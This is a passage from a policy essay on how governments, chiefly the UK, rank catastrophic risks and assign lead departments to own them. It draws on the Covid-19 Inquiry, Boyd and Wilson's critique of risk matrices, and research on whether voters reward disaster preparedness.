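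Boyd and Wilson cite Kohler's finding that only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact categories roughly matching the harm done by Covid-19. Even those categories could not distinguish Covid-19 from a worse pandemic. When Boyd and Wilson tried the Swiss method in a workshop on how nuclear war and nuclear winter would affect a country outside the fighting, they found the top categories "seriously inadequate".

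### How assumptions change the order

In a 2023 paper, Boyd and Wilson tested how much a ranking of risks depends on choices that readers of a risk register rarely see. They invented six risks with different probabilities and consequences and ranked them by expected deaths. They then varied whether they used a challenging scenario or the worst case, whether they looked one year or fifty years ahead, whether they discounted future losses at 3 per cent a year or not at all, and which decision rule they applied. The order of the risks changed in seven of the eight analyses. Because the risks were invented, the result shows that these choices can alter a ranking, but not how often they would alter a real one.

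They also plotted the six risks on a matrix. Risks B, D and F fell close together in the upper right, the region of highest priority, although D had 20 times as many expected deaths as B. In other examples, the risk with the most expected deaths ended up level with minor, common events.

Boyd and Wilson want governments to replace the matrix with a published numerical ranking of risks by expected harm, for an agreed type of scenario, period and discount rate. They also suggest a treemap, a chart in which the area of each rectangle is proportional to the number of deaths. By their figures, Covid-19 caused 95 per cent of this century's disaster deaths even on the conservative official count, so its rectangle would cover nearly the whole chart. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the 2008 cyclone in Myanmar and the 2010 Haiti earthquake would all fit in the remaining 5 per cent.

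A numerical ranking would correct the worst distortions of the matrix, but it could make rough guesses look precise. Boyd and Wilson accept that any chart rests on assumptions and can obscure uncertainty. The British register conveys uncertainty better than a bare list of numbers would, because its page on each risk has lines extending from the plotted dot to show how uncertain the scores are.

### The reasonable worst-case scenario

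Every British score depends on the scenario a department chose to represent the risk. Officials use the reasonable worst case for every risk so that they do not compare the mildest version of one hazard with the most severe version of another. In 2010 Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, was uneasy that people would read such a scenario as a prediction.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* describes what happened when one scenario was used to represent too wide a range of risks. Before Covid-19, the national risk assessment had only two scenarios for human infectious disease. The 2019 edition estimated that an influenza pandemic would make 32.8 million people ill and kill 820,000, while any other emerging disease would cause 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. Covid-19 fell between these two scenarios, whose death tolls differed by a factor of 4,100.

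The smaller scenario was based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003. The scientific committee that advised on it had called an event of that size probable, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. The inquiry judged that the health department made a significant error by basing the scenario on SARS alone, which implied that a disease other than influenza would not spread easily enough to cause a pandemic. The inquiry accepted that influenza was the greatest pandemic risk, as experts across the Western world had advised. But it rejected the claim that Covid-19 was an unforeseeable "black swan", because SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease, had shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible.

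The two scenarios also rested on different assumptions about the government's response. The influenza scenario left out countermeasures, on the grounds that nobody could predict their effect. The other scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Officials were therefore comparing the harm from influenza without a response to the harm from the other disease with one. The inquiry found that planners had treated mass illness as inevitable and had hardly considered how to stop it. Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the prime minister in 2013 that officials made much better use of the assessment in handling emergencies than in preventing them.

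Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office secretariat responsible for the assessment from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach, telling the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that the system relied on building capabilities and adapting them quickly. Her team did not have the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. These are good reasons not to write a dozen scenarios for each of some 90 risks, but much weaker reasons not to add one for a non-influenza pandemic. That scenario would have filled the most important gap.

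The inquiry recommended a range of scenarios, up to and beyond the reasonable worst case. In its formal reply, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not depend on a single scenario. It said Cabinet Office guidance already requires departments to produce several, and that the national assessment presents them separately where they need different plans. It promised to make the variations more prominent and to state the assumptions behind each scenario more consistently. It also cited a more detailed assessment of health risks, which explores several planning assumptions, including scenarios with countermeasures. But the government kept the reasonable worst case as its benchmark for building general response capabilities. In a progress update that summer, the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) marked the inquiry's first recommendation as closed,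 but not the one on risk assessment.

Keeping the benchmark is practical because planners need a figure to decide how many hospital beds or generators to provide. However, its definition excludes highly unlikely extremes, so general capabilities built to that standard will be too small for most global catastrophes. Planners could keep using the benchmark to size stockpiles, then test the resulting plans against something far worse to learn which parts fail first.

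### Giving likelihood less weight

The government had already received much of this advice. In January 2021 the UK Cabinet Office commissioned the first external review of its method from the Royal Academy of Engineering. The review reached officials that September and made 13 recommendations, according to Manufacturing Management's *Royal Academy of Engineering comments on government response to COVID inquiry report*. The Academy recommended a range of scenarios for each risk and a cross-government study of how risks connect.

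The Academy's most radical proposal was that "likelihood should not be the main driver for prioritisation", because officials often cannot estimate it with confidence. It wanted them to base decisions on impact and preparedness instead. Two equally destructive risks would then rank differently if the country had a tested plan for one and none for the other. The Covid-19 Inquiry agreed that likelihood should count for less, as did several witnesses, including Walport and his successor Sir Patrick Vallance.

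In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton, a Cambridge research affiliate, draws on twelve interviews with civil servants and a study of British preparations for Covid-19. Hilton found that the national assessment did too little to explore unlikely, high-impact risks and risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

Ranking by preparedness would help with global catastrophes, for which most countries have prepared very little. But impact can be as hard to estimate as likelihood, as with the harm that advanced AI might do. Officials who set likelihood aside would also have no obvious reason to put a pandemic ahead of an asteroid impact that would kill as many people. The Academy's advice avoids this problem if officials still use likelihood as a secondary factor or set a minimum likelihood for including a risk in the assessment.

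The government promised that by 2026 it would pilot an assessment based on preparedness instead of likelihood. The 2026 register still ranks risks by likelihood and impact.

### Expected loss when the probabilities are guesses

Boyd and Wilson prefer to measure risks by expected loss, which counts each death equally and weights it by its probability. This measure also fits the cost-benefit methods that finance ministries already use. To calculate it properly, analysts must multiply the chance of every possible severity of an event by the harm it would cause, then add up the results.

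Using a single scenario to compare risks can easily lead to mistakes. In 2018 officials told a new health secretary that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3 per cent a year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. Multiplying these figures gives 22,500 expected deaths a year, which is too high because 3 per cent was the chance of any influenza pandemic, including a mild one, while the death toll was for one of the worst.

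An average can also mislead planners about the kind of loss they face. The UK Government's *The value of resilience*, a study of cyber-attacks on financial firms, found that firms may have no material losses in many years, while a 1-in-100 loss at a large firm could approach £466 million. In the worked example, the catastrophe's 30,000 expected deaths average two outcomes, no deaths and 30 million. A country could absorb 30,000 deaths over five years but might not survive as a functioning state after losing nearly half its people. Someone who cares about that difference would rank the catastrophe even higher than its expected deaths suggest.

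The most serious objection is that nobody has reliable probabilities for these events. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* makes this objection about technology risks. Under uncertainty in the strict sense, no probability has a firm basis, but Bayesian methods will always produce one because they treat a probability as a degree of belief. A ranking built on such numbers can look scientific when it mostly reflects the opinions of the people consulted. Estimates for nuclear war in the American assessment ranged very widely, which suggests that a ranking could depend heavily on whom a government asks.

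*Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a study of expert judgement about melting ice sheets and sea levels, gives the contrary view. Specialists in nuclear safety and volcanoes have always worked with too little data and unproven models. A probability in these fields measures the experts' uncertainty, so it makes no sense to complain that the true probability is unknown. Analysts can test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. On this view, "deep uncertainty" is often an excuse for going back to unstructured group discussion.

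This is a good argument against leaving the judgement to an informal meeting, since ministers who refuse to state a probability still act on a vague sense of one. It is less convincing for risks with no precedent. Test questions about ice sheets can show an expert's skill because the answers can be checked against measurements, but no similar test exists for human extinction. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* surveys the techniques available for existential hazards, all of which have limitations. They range from opinion polls and simplified models to fault trees, which break a disaster down into the failures that would have to occur together.

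Officials can often make a decision without agreeing on a risk's probability. In the worked example, the catastrophe has more expected deaths than the pandemic if its chance over five years is above about 1 in 7,500 (the pandemic's 4,000 expected deaths divided by the catastrophe's 30 million deaths). It has more than the flood if its chance is above 1 in 3 million. Experts who could never agree on an exact probability might still agree that it is above one of these thresholds. If their estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, ministers at least know which disagreement matters to the decision.

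### Planning for the worst case

Another response to unreliable probabilities is to leave them out. Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to a list of risks, this reasoning puts the most destructive scenario first. In support of moving in this direction, Sir Oliver Letwin, who was responsible for resilience as a minister, told the inquiry that a very unlikely event with a huge impact still has a huge impact if it happens.

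The rule is hard to use if taken literally. The catastrophe in the example would stay at the top even if its chance were one in a trillion, and someone could always displace it by imagining something worse. All risks of human extinction would tie for first, so the rule could not help a government choose between asteroids and engineered pandemics. Precautions can have terrible worst cases too. A ban on some kinds of virus research might prevent an accident but might also delay the vaccine for a natural pandemic.

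In a more practical, restricted version, officials could discard scenarios below some minimum likelihood and rank the rest mainly by impact. They would only need to know whether a risk was above or below the minimum, which is easier than estimating its probability. Wherever they set the minimum, though, a small change in an estimate could remove a top-ranked catastrophe from the list.

### Ranking measures and shared weaknesses

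Governments reduce risks by spending money on particular measures, so many economists would rank the available measures by how much harm each prevents for its cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that £100 million could halve the flood's expected deaths (preventing 5), cut the pandemic's by a tenth (preventing 400) or cut the catastrophe's by a thousandth (preventing 30). The pandemic measure would come first, although the catastrophe is the larger risk. If researchers found a way to cut the catastrophe's expected deaths by 2 per cent for the same price, that measure would prevent 600 and would rank first instead.

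Boyd and Wilson believe that standard cost-effectiveness analysis would already favour action on several of the largest risks. But to use it, officials need to know how well each measure works as well as how likely the event is. They have decades of records for flood walls but almost none for efforts to prevent nuclear war, so applying the analysis strictly would favour measures with good data. It would also require a list of possible measures, and nobody is likely to develop measures for a risk that the assessment has left out. It is therefore best to compare measures later, when the government decides what to fund.

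A government that starts from vulnerabilities can rank those instead of the risks. If a solar storm, a cyber-attack and an equipment fault could each cut off the electricity supply, then backup power deserves high priority even if none of the three does on its own. This approach also accounts for how one emergency affects others, which the British assessment long neglected. Vallance warned the Cabinet Office about this in July 2019, and an official board noted in 2022 that the assessment still did not fully analyse the harm that lockdowns and similar measures could do. UK GDP had fallen by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown.

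The government added an analysis of linked risks in 2023 and has built a digital version of the assessment that shows officials which effects would worsen if several risks happened at once. The methods are still new, and *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* lists tracing consequences from one system to another as a research priority. A ranking of weaknesses can also miss a risk that has little in common with others, such as a pathogen that needs its own vaccine.

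### Foreign deaths, future generations and discounting

All these ways of ranking except a pure count of shared weaknesses depend on whose losses officials include. British departments score mainly domestic effects, though they make some allowance for damage to international relations and for displaced people. The UK has less than 1 per cent of the world's population, so counting everyone would multiply the death toll of a hazard that struck all countries equally by more than 100, but would not change the toll of a British flood. The change would be greatest for disasters centred elsewhere. A nuclear exchange between two other states can share a cell with flooding partly because a famine abroad adds so little to a domestic score.

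Scoring risks by the harm they would do at home makes sense for deciding how much food or medicine to store. It works less well for prevention, which mostly benefits people abroad. Departments could report harm at home and harm worldwide separately, and let ministers decide how much weight to give the worldwide figure.

Discounting changes how risks rank only when their losses fall at different times. A discount rate of 3 per cent roughly halves the total for any steady yearly loss over fifty years, so the ranking of steady risks does not change. But one risk might cause 1,000 expected deaths a year for fifty years, and another none for thirty years and then 3,000 a year for twenty. Without discounting, the second is worse, with 60,000 deaths to the first's 50,000. At 3 per cent, the first is worse, with about 25,700 to 18,400. Discounting therefore raises the priority of familiar dangers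 relative to growing ones, such as those from new technologies.

Economists have a strong reason to discount future money, because people who expect to be richer later will value an extra pound less. It is less clear that this reasoning applies to lives. At an annual discount rate of 3 per cent, a death five hundred years from now would count for less than a millionth of a death today, making the far future almost irrelevant to any decision. A government could discount costs but count lives equally whenever they occur, or discount future lives only for the chance that those people will never exist.

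How governments count future people matters most for existential risk. With a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction and about 8 billion people alive, the expected toll is 80,000 deaths worldwide. If extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, and each counted as much as a present one, the expected loss would rise by a million. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing future lives is a loss of this kind. Boyd and Wilson, whose own case counts only people alive today, add that appeals to the distant future may make it harder to get these risks assessed.

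Experts can estimate how many people an eruption would kill abroad or fifty years from now, but they have no special authority on how much those deaths should count. The public debate that Boyd and Wilson propose could address assumptions about this before anyone argues about particular risks, but it would be slow and might not end in agreement. Officials could meanwhile publish the ranking under two or three sets of assumptions, so that ministers can see which risks stay near the top under all of them.

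## Giving each risk an owner in government

Once a government has ranked its risks, it has to decide who will deal with each one. A risk owner makes sure that the work gets done and answers for the result, though it seldom does all the work itself and often relies on bodies it does not control. In the UK the owner is normally a lead government department, and the government publishes a list of which department leads on each kind of emergency. The main dispute about this model concerns emergencies such as pandemics, which affect every department at once.

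### What an owner does at each stage

The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) divides the owner's job into six stages. The first is anticipation, in which officials watch for new or changing hazards and choose which ones to prepare for. They then assess the likelihood and impact of possible scenarios, including the reasonable worst case. Prevention means stopping an emergency or making it less severe. Nobody can stop a severe solar storm, for example, but the owner can press grid operators to keep spare transformers. Preparation means writing plans for response and recovery and testing them in exercises. During the response, the owner coordinates central government's decisions about the immediate effects, such as which areas get mobile generators after a solar storm. Recovery can take much longer, and includes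 rebuilding infrastructure and helping communities return to normal.

The UK Government's *The Amber Book* (2025), the manual for managing crises in central government, sets out what a risk's owner, the lead department, does during a response. The department collects and shares reports on the situation. It writes a plan for the particular emergency, coordinates the departments and agencies that carry it out, arranges scientific advice and keeps the public informed. It also briefs ministers, accounts to Parliament and leads on evidence for any later public inquiry. A department that has never rehearsed these duties will find them hard to learn during an emergency.

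Ownership of a risk can pass from one department to another because different stages of an emergency require different skills and contacts. In England, the environment department, Defra, leads the response to major floods. The local government ministry leads the recovery, which involves rehousing people and repairing towns and depends heavily on councils.

When one department hands a risk to another, the new lead has to find out what its predecessor promised and spent. It may also put off its own planning because recovery seems far away. The Amber Book therefore requires the department leading the response to consider recovery throughout and to arrange a smooth transition.

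Splitting the stages can also weaken the incentive to prevent a disaster. If one department is responsible for flood defences and another for repairs, the first pays for a new flood wall but much of the saving goes to the second. A finance ministry can correct for this if it looks at both budgets together.

Individuals are answerable for each department's work. The permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, answers to the secretary of state, who answers to Parliament. But the published list names only organisations, so an outsider can't use it to find the official who works on a particular risk.

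### The British list of lead departments

The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and helps run the government, decides who leads on each risk. It usually chooses the department that already makes policy on the subject. For example, the Treasury makes policy on financial services, so it also leads on the risk of their disruption. The 2023 edition of the list covers somewhat more than the public risk register, because departments also have to look out for new risks. The list omits a few risks for national security reasons.

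The entries below come from that edition. For devolved matters, they show the lead for England, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments lead in their own nations.

| Emergency | Identification and assessment | Prevention, preparation and response | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious human disease | Health department | Health department; the workplace regulator leads on preventing releases from workplaces | Health department |
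| Biological attack (other than on the water supply) | Home Office | Home Office | Defra |
| Flooding | Defra | Defra | Local government ministry |
| Volcanic eruption that disrupts air traffic | Met Office identifies, transport department assesses | Transport department | Transport department |
| Severe space weather | Met Office | Science department for satellites, transport department for aviation, energy department for the grid | The same three departments |

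The health department's entry covers only natural outbreaks and accidental releases from laboratories. The Home Office leads on deliberate attacks, and the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace regulator, leads on keeping dangerous pathogens from escaping from workplaces. Dividing pandemic prevention among three bodies by possible cause is sensible, because catching terrorists takes different skills from inspecting laboratories. But the division could cause trouble in a response, because it might take a few weeks to find out whether a new disease was natural, accidental or deliberate.

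The transport department leads on volcanoes because the entry covers only eruptions that disrupt air traffic. If an eruption ruined harvests across the hemisphere, Defra would lead in England under the entry for disruption of food supply.

The list mixes causes, such as eruptions, with effects, such as food shortages. Entries for effects are useful for catastrophes that have no entry of their own. The natural hazards listed do not include an asteroid impact, for instance, but the food supply entry would still apply after one. A department that owns an effect can prepare for it whatever the cause, but has much less reason to work on preventing a particular cause. Defra, for example, is unlikely to take an interest in deflecting asteroids.

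Once the Met Office, the national weather service, has assessed space weather, responsibility is split by type of damage, with no overall lead. Responsibility for severe storms on Earth is split the same way, but under the list the Cabinet Office coordinates from the outset if the effects cut across departments. The space weather entry has no such provision, although a solar storm could hit satellites, aircraft and the grid at the same time.

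### What the Cabinet Office expects of departments

The Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026), published on 26 November, sets a common baseline for how well departments have to lead on their risks, which a list of lead departments does not provide. The 79-page guidance covers lead departments, the departments that support them and the Cabinet Office itself.

The Cabinet Office sets out what it expects of lead departments at each stage they are designated to lead. For floods, for example, Defra would use the expectations for response, and the local government ministry would use those for recovery. The government's "resilience cycle" has eight stages: anticipation, assessment, prevention or mitigation, preparation, validation and assurance, response, recovery, and learning and improvement. Owners now have to consider testing and learning as separate stages, because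 the 2023 list treated testing as part of preparation and had no stage for learning.

Supporting departments have to help the lead department because each is responsible for the effects within its own sectors. In 2025, the Cabinet Office gave the example of a national power cut, in which the energy department would work with the electricity system operator to restore power as fast as possible while other departments dealt with the effects on services such as hospitals and schools. Lead departments should also help supporting departments, and under the 2023 list they were already expected to do so when they controlled something the others needed.

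The Cabinet Office helps departments prepare for major emergencies and takes a leadership role in whole-system catastrophic ones. In 2023, it had committed only to "consider how it could support" lead departments on the highest-impact risks.

A single baseline lets ministers and auditors compare departments fairly, and a department can no longer excuse poor preparation by saying nobody told it what to do. But the Set is guidance, so a department that falls short of it does not break the law. Departments are also supposed to assess themselves against it, and a risk's owner has an interest in reporting that all is well. The Set is meant to support outside assurance too, which will matter more if departments assess themselves generously.

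In July 2025 the Cabinet Office planned to publish its expectations by the end of that year, with minimum requirements and examples of good practice. It had also incorporated the separate guidance on managing catastrophic risks that it had promised after the Covid-19 Inquiry. The November 2026 version appeared almost eleven months late.

### Who leads when an emergency affects everything

In Britain, local bodies such as the police, councils and the health service handle most emergencies without help from ministers. Under the Amber Book, a lead department coordinates the national response when an emergency affects several sectors, or one sector severely, and local bodies cannot manage it alone. The top tier is COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where ministers and officials meet to manage the most serious crises. The government uses COBR when effects spread from sector to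 sector across the country, when the emergency exceeds the lead department's capacity or powers, or when events differ greatly from what planners assumed.

At this top tier the Cabinet Office usually coordinates the response, but it leads in what the Amber Book calls "whole-of-system crises". A global catastrophe that reached the UK would almost certainly be one. If the crisis lasted, the prime minister would replace the COBR meetings with new cabinet committees, typically one for strategy and one for operations.

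The Covid-19 Inquiry had gone further in 2024, calling on the government to abolish the lead-department model for whole-system emergencies and put the Cabinet Office in charge, which would lead preparation across departments, monitor their work, help them correct problems and take unresolved ones to senior ministers. The government refused to abolish the model. According to Civil Service World's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*, it replied in January 2025 that it agreed with a greater role for the Cabinet Office, but "in addition to" the lead-department model.

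#### The case for abolishing the model

Before Covid-19, the health department owned the pandemic risk, so its view of pandemics shaped the whole government's preparations. It mistakenly based a scenario on SARS alone, and the error carried over into those preparations because no other body was responsible for correcting it.

A health department is also badly placed to prepare for much of what happens in a pandemic, because it does not run schools, borders or the tax system. Its secretary of state can ask the education secretary to plan for school closures but cannot order this, because the two are equals. Only someone acting for the prime minister can settle a disagreement between them. The national risk assessment was slow to analyse the harm from lockdowns, and most of that harm fell outside the health department's responsibilities.

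Abolition would also make it clearer who is responsible. If the Cabinet Office owned every whole-system risk, it could not blame another department for a missing plan.

#### The case for keeping it

The Cabinet Office argued in its July 2025 update on the inquiry's recommendations that the department that deals with a sector every day should also plan for its emergencies, because it has the expertise, policy tools and contacts. It added that if the centre duplicated this work, hospitals or power companies might not know whom to talk to or whose plan to follow.

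In the power cut example, the energy department already works with the system operator. A Cabinet Office team would have to build that relationship from nothing or go through the energy department. The same would be true of relationships with virologists, vaccine makers and public health laboratories in a pandemic. Departments might also put less effort into a risk if they thought the Cabinet Office was now responsible for it.

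Central ownership does not guarantee better judgement either. The Cabinet Office ran the national risk assessment before Covid-19, but it did not correct the two disease scenarios and lacked the capacity to explore many more. Making the same office responsible for preparation would have achieved little without more staff and expertise.

Emergencies also constantly distract the centre of government. In 2025 the government merged its long-term resilience team with its crisis team to form the COBR Directorate. The Cabinet Office reported that in a single year the government's crisis structures dealt with heatwaves, drought, three damaging January storms, two terrorist attacks, conflict in the Middle East, a meningitis outbreak in Kent and a hantavirus outbreak on a ship. A directorate with both jobs can easily take staff off a pandemic plan to deal with a storm, although planners may learn a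 lot from sitting next to people who manage real emergencies.

#### What the government changed

As a compromise, the government now has the Cabinet Office "co-lead" each whole-system risk with the lead department. The two jointly chair boards for some catastrophic risks. These boards meet more often than before, examine individual sectors' plans in more depth and can pass problems up to a committee of ministers. The Cabinet Office has also written an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk, with help from the lead department. Each plan gives indicative thresholds for moving to a Cabinet Office-led response and describes the structures, roles and data that response would need. Officials have also compared existing plans with the likely knock-on effects to find gaps.

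These changes meet the inquiry's demand more fully on response than on preparation. The Cabinet Office leads the response to a whole-system crisis, but it only "co-sponsors" the planning with the department that owns the risk. Yet most of the mistakes the inquiry criticised were made in preparation, years before Covid-19 appeared. It is hard to know whether a Cabinet Office co-chair would have caught them. Someone from outside the health department might have asked why there was no plan to contain a new coronavirus, or deferred to the specialists.

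A lead department may also lose time by hesitating to hand over a crisis that it thinks it can manage. This can happen when an emergency builds up over weeks or months, and the Amber Book gives the example of an outbreak of a new disease abroad. To guard against such delays, the government allows either the lead department or the Cabinet Office to call for escalation. The Cabinet Office then advises the prime minister's office on whether to convene COBR. The thresholds for particular risks are in internal plans, however, so outsiders cannot judge whether they are low enough.

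On balance, the government is more convincing about expertise and the inquiry about authority. Co-leadership can combine expertise with authority only if the Cabinet Office can overrule a department whose plans are poor and everyone knows who is responsible for what. Parliament could test this by asking who would be responsible if the UK had no workable plan for a new pandemic. If the health department and the Cabinet Office each named the other, the reform would have made ownership less clear. To give the central role a clear owner, a House of Lords committee instead proposed a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, according to the UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026).

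### New Zealand's lead agencies

New Zealand also gives each kind of emergency a lead agency, normally the one with the relevant expertise and legal powers. The health ministry leads on human disease, the Ministry for Primary Industries on animal diseases and plant pests, and the police on terrorism. Unlike the UK, New Zealand also has a specialist body, the National Emergency Management Agency, that leads on earthquakes, tsunamis and volcanic eruptions. In the UK, the local government ministry leads on earthquakes in England and the transport department on volcanic ash.

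A specialist agency can develop emergency management skills that a policy department uses only occasionally, but it has less control over policies that affect how much harm a disaster does, such as building rules or food imports. According to the McGuinness Institute (2025), a New Zealand think tank, the country's arrangements are spread across various laws and policies, most of which are connected to its emergency management agency. The agency has its own chief executive and works autonomously within a larger department. The government arranged to move it in September 2025 from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to the Department of Internal Affairs.

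When an emergency involves many agencies, their chief executives meet in the Officials' Committee for Domestic and External Security Coordination, or ODESC. The head of the prime minister's department chairs it. The lead agency continues to run operations, while the committee settles priorities between agencies and advises ministers. Its nearest British equivalent, COBR, meets as a cabinet committee, whereas ODESC consists of officials.

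Chief executives can commit their agencies' staff quickly, and they usually keep their jobs when ministers change. But each also runs an agency with its own priorities and minister. A committee like this is good at coordinating the owners of risks but much less suited to owning one, because no single member would have to answer for it.

New Zealand also moved overall coordination of its Covid-19 response to a group within the prime minister's department. Its experience supports the inquiry's view that a health ministry can't run the whole response to a pandemic, but it is weaker evidence about who should own the preparation.

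### How ownership fails

#### No owner

In the simplest case, the official table has a gap, as New Zealand's older one did for space weather. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, has described an assessment in an Eastern European country that found risks nobody in government owned. An assessment is a good time to find such gaps, provided assessors ask who leads on each risk and record when nobody does.

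In Britain, every risk in the national assessment has a lead department. This can hide gaps in ownership, because a hazard that no department proposes may never enter the assessment. The Cabinet Office can lead temporarily when it is unclear who should be in charge of an emergency, but by then it is too late to prevent the emergency or prepare for it.

#### Several owners

A risk with too many owners can be neglected as much as a risk with none, because each owner can assume that another is doing the work. Signs of this problem include two plans for the same event with different assumptions, and meetings that end without a decision because nobody present has the authority to make one. In its 2026 report, the House of Lords committee counted dozens of British committees, strategies, plans and frameworks with "resilience" in the title. Most were unconnected, and the committee found much duplication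 and little consistency.

Sharing a risk among departments works when its parts are separate. The British list divides strikes among eight departments with no obvious difficulty, because the education department can deal with a teachers' strike without knowing much about a postal one. Sharing works badly when the parts interact, as they would after a solar storm. Airports would need electricity as well as satellite navigation, so the transport department's plan would depend on the energy department's.

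The department best placed to lead can also change during an emergency. The Amber Book gives the example of a fuel shortage that turns into public disorder, which would be more a matter for the Home Office than for the energy department. The Cabinet Office would then advise the prime minister's office on who should lead. When several departments have to share a risk, a government can name one coordinator in advance and leave the specialist work divided among them.

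#### An owner without money or powers

Some owners are responsible for a risk but lack the money or authority to act on it. They may write a sensible plan that relies on equipment nobody has paid for, or repeat the same warning in each annual report. Many issue guidance because they can do nothing else without someone else's permission. Public health agencies are in this position when they struggle for steady funding, as a senior epidemiologist described to Nathan and Hyams.

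The British list avoids leaving a risk with a body that can't act on it. The Met Office can forecast a solar storm but has no authority over power companies, so the energy department takes over once the assessment is done. Moving whole-system risks entirely to the Cabinet Office could create a similar problem, because departments would keep most of the money and legal powers. Before assigning a risk, a government can list the main measures needed to manage it and check who controls the budget and legal powers for each. If the proposed owner controls almost none of those budgets and powers, the government needs to choose a different owner or transfer some of that control.

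#### An owner that promotes the activity

A department that promotes an industry may be reluctant to restrict it. Warning signs include public reassurance that goes further than the evidence, long delays over safety rules, and safety staff who report to the people in charge of growth. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear safety regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan replaced it with an independent regulator the following year.

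Britain had a similar problem with food. During the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis of the 1990s, the agriculture ministry was responsible both for supporting farmers and for much of food safety. The government later created the independent Food Standards Agency, which now leads on food contamination in England.

Separation has a drawback, because the department that works with an industry usually understands it best. A reasonable compromise is to have that department prepare for accidents and give an independent regulator the power to restrict the activity. Many organisations also use the "three lines of defence" model, in which central overseers and auditors check the risk owner's work. British policy is that owning a risk will not conflict with a regulator's other duties or weaken its independence. If a regulator cannot carry out all of a lead's duties in an emergency, the Cabinet Office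 will look for a more suitable department. This policy protects regulators, but it does not cover lead departments that sponsor the industry causing the risk.

#### An owner for response but none for prevention

Governments can easily miss that no one is working to prevent a risk, because a risk with a lead department and a response plan appears to be under control. One sign of this failure is that every action in the plan begins after the disaster has started. Another is that the lead department cannot name anything it is doing to make the event less likely. British pandemic planning before Covid-19 had this weakness, as it treated mass illness as inevitable.

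The British list puts prevention, preparation and response in one column, which makes the problem harder to see because a department can appear as the lead for all three while working on only one. Only the entry for pathogens released from workplaces splits the roles, naming the workplace regulator for prevention and the health department for response. Splitting every entry this way would take almost no effort and would show which risks have nobody working to prevent them.

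For some global catastrophes, preventing the event and handling its consequences at home are clearly jobs for different people. Diplomats and defence officials can do something to reduce the chance of a nuclear war between other countries, but they have no particular skill in feeding Britain after one. Nobody can prevent a supereruption, so its owner would have to focus on limiting the damage, for example by protecting food supplies. In both cases the government has to name an owner for the domestic consequences and one for any work on the cause, and give each enough authority to get other departments to act.

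## Making ministers answerable for preparedness

A department may be responsible for a risk for decades, but the ministers who decide what it does about that risk often leave within a year or two. Officials can draft a plan for a pandemic or a solar storm, but a minister chooses whether to fund it, change it or postpone it. To make ministers answerable for preparedness, a government has to ensure that someone outside the department can ask them to explain these choices, and that they face consequences if their explanation is poor.

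### What ministers and officials answer for

By British convention, ministers answer to Parliament for everything their departments do, including decisions that junior officials take in their name. Because the health department is responsible for managing pandemic risk, MPs can question the health secretary about the department's plans. Officials also give evidence to Parliament, but they speak for their ministers and do not criticise government policy.

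Permanent secretaries, as "accounting officers", also answer personally to Parliament for whether their department spends public money properly and gets good value from it. A permanent secretary who thinks a minister's spending decision fails this standard can ask for a written instruction, which records that the minister insisted. Because the procedure is mainly a check on what departments spend, a minister's decision to leave an emergency stockpile unfunded would seldom trigger it, although that decision could do the country far more harm than a poor spending decision.

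Responsibility below that level is fairly clear. The COBR Directorate coordinates planning and crisis management, and a single director oversees every phase of that work, according to a written answer by Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister (republished in Parallel Parliament's *Emergencies*, 2026). But a director ranks two grades below a permanent secretary and cannot order another department to improve a weak plan. The House of Lords committee that reported in November 2026 wants a Chief Resilience Officer at permanent secretary level, who could deal with the heads of departments as an equal. That official would still need a minister's help whenever another minister refused to act.

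### What voters reward

Ministers most want to please voters, so it matters whether voters notice preparation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested this by combining county results from US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and of federal spending on relief and on preparedness. It examined whether the president's party did better where the government had spent more on each.

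Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. They also estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage. By those estimates, a president who moved $1 million from relief to preparedness would save the country about $15 million but could expect to lose votes.

The $15 estimate is much higher than the fourfold average return that the 2021 Lords committee cited. It comes from comparing counties, but the government did not award preparedness grants at random, and the counties that win them may be better run in other ways. Even a fourfold return would make preparedness a good investment, but a minister who gets no credit for that investment has little reason to make it.

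Later research supports the finding on relief. Gasper and Reeves (2011), in *Make It Rain?*, found that American voters punished presidents who turned down a governor's request for disaster aid and rewarded the governor who had asked. Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011), in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, estimated that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe floods raised the ruling party's vote by about 7 percentage points in the affected areas, and that about a quarter of the gain lasted until the next election three years later.

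Neither study tested whether voters reward preparedness, so there is much less evidence for that half of the argument. Preparedness spending is also hard for voters to see, so they may have been either indifferent to it or unaware of it. Publishing more about preparedness could change ministers' incentives if voters are uninformed, but would do little if voters don't care.

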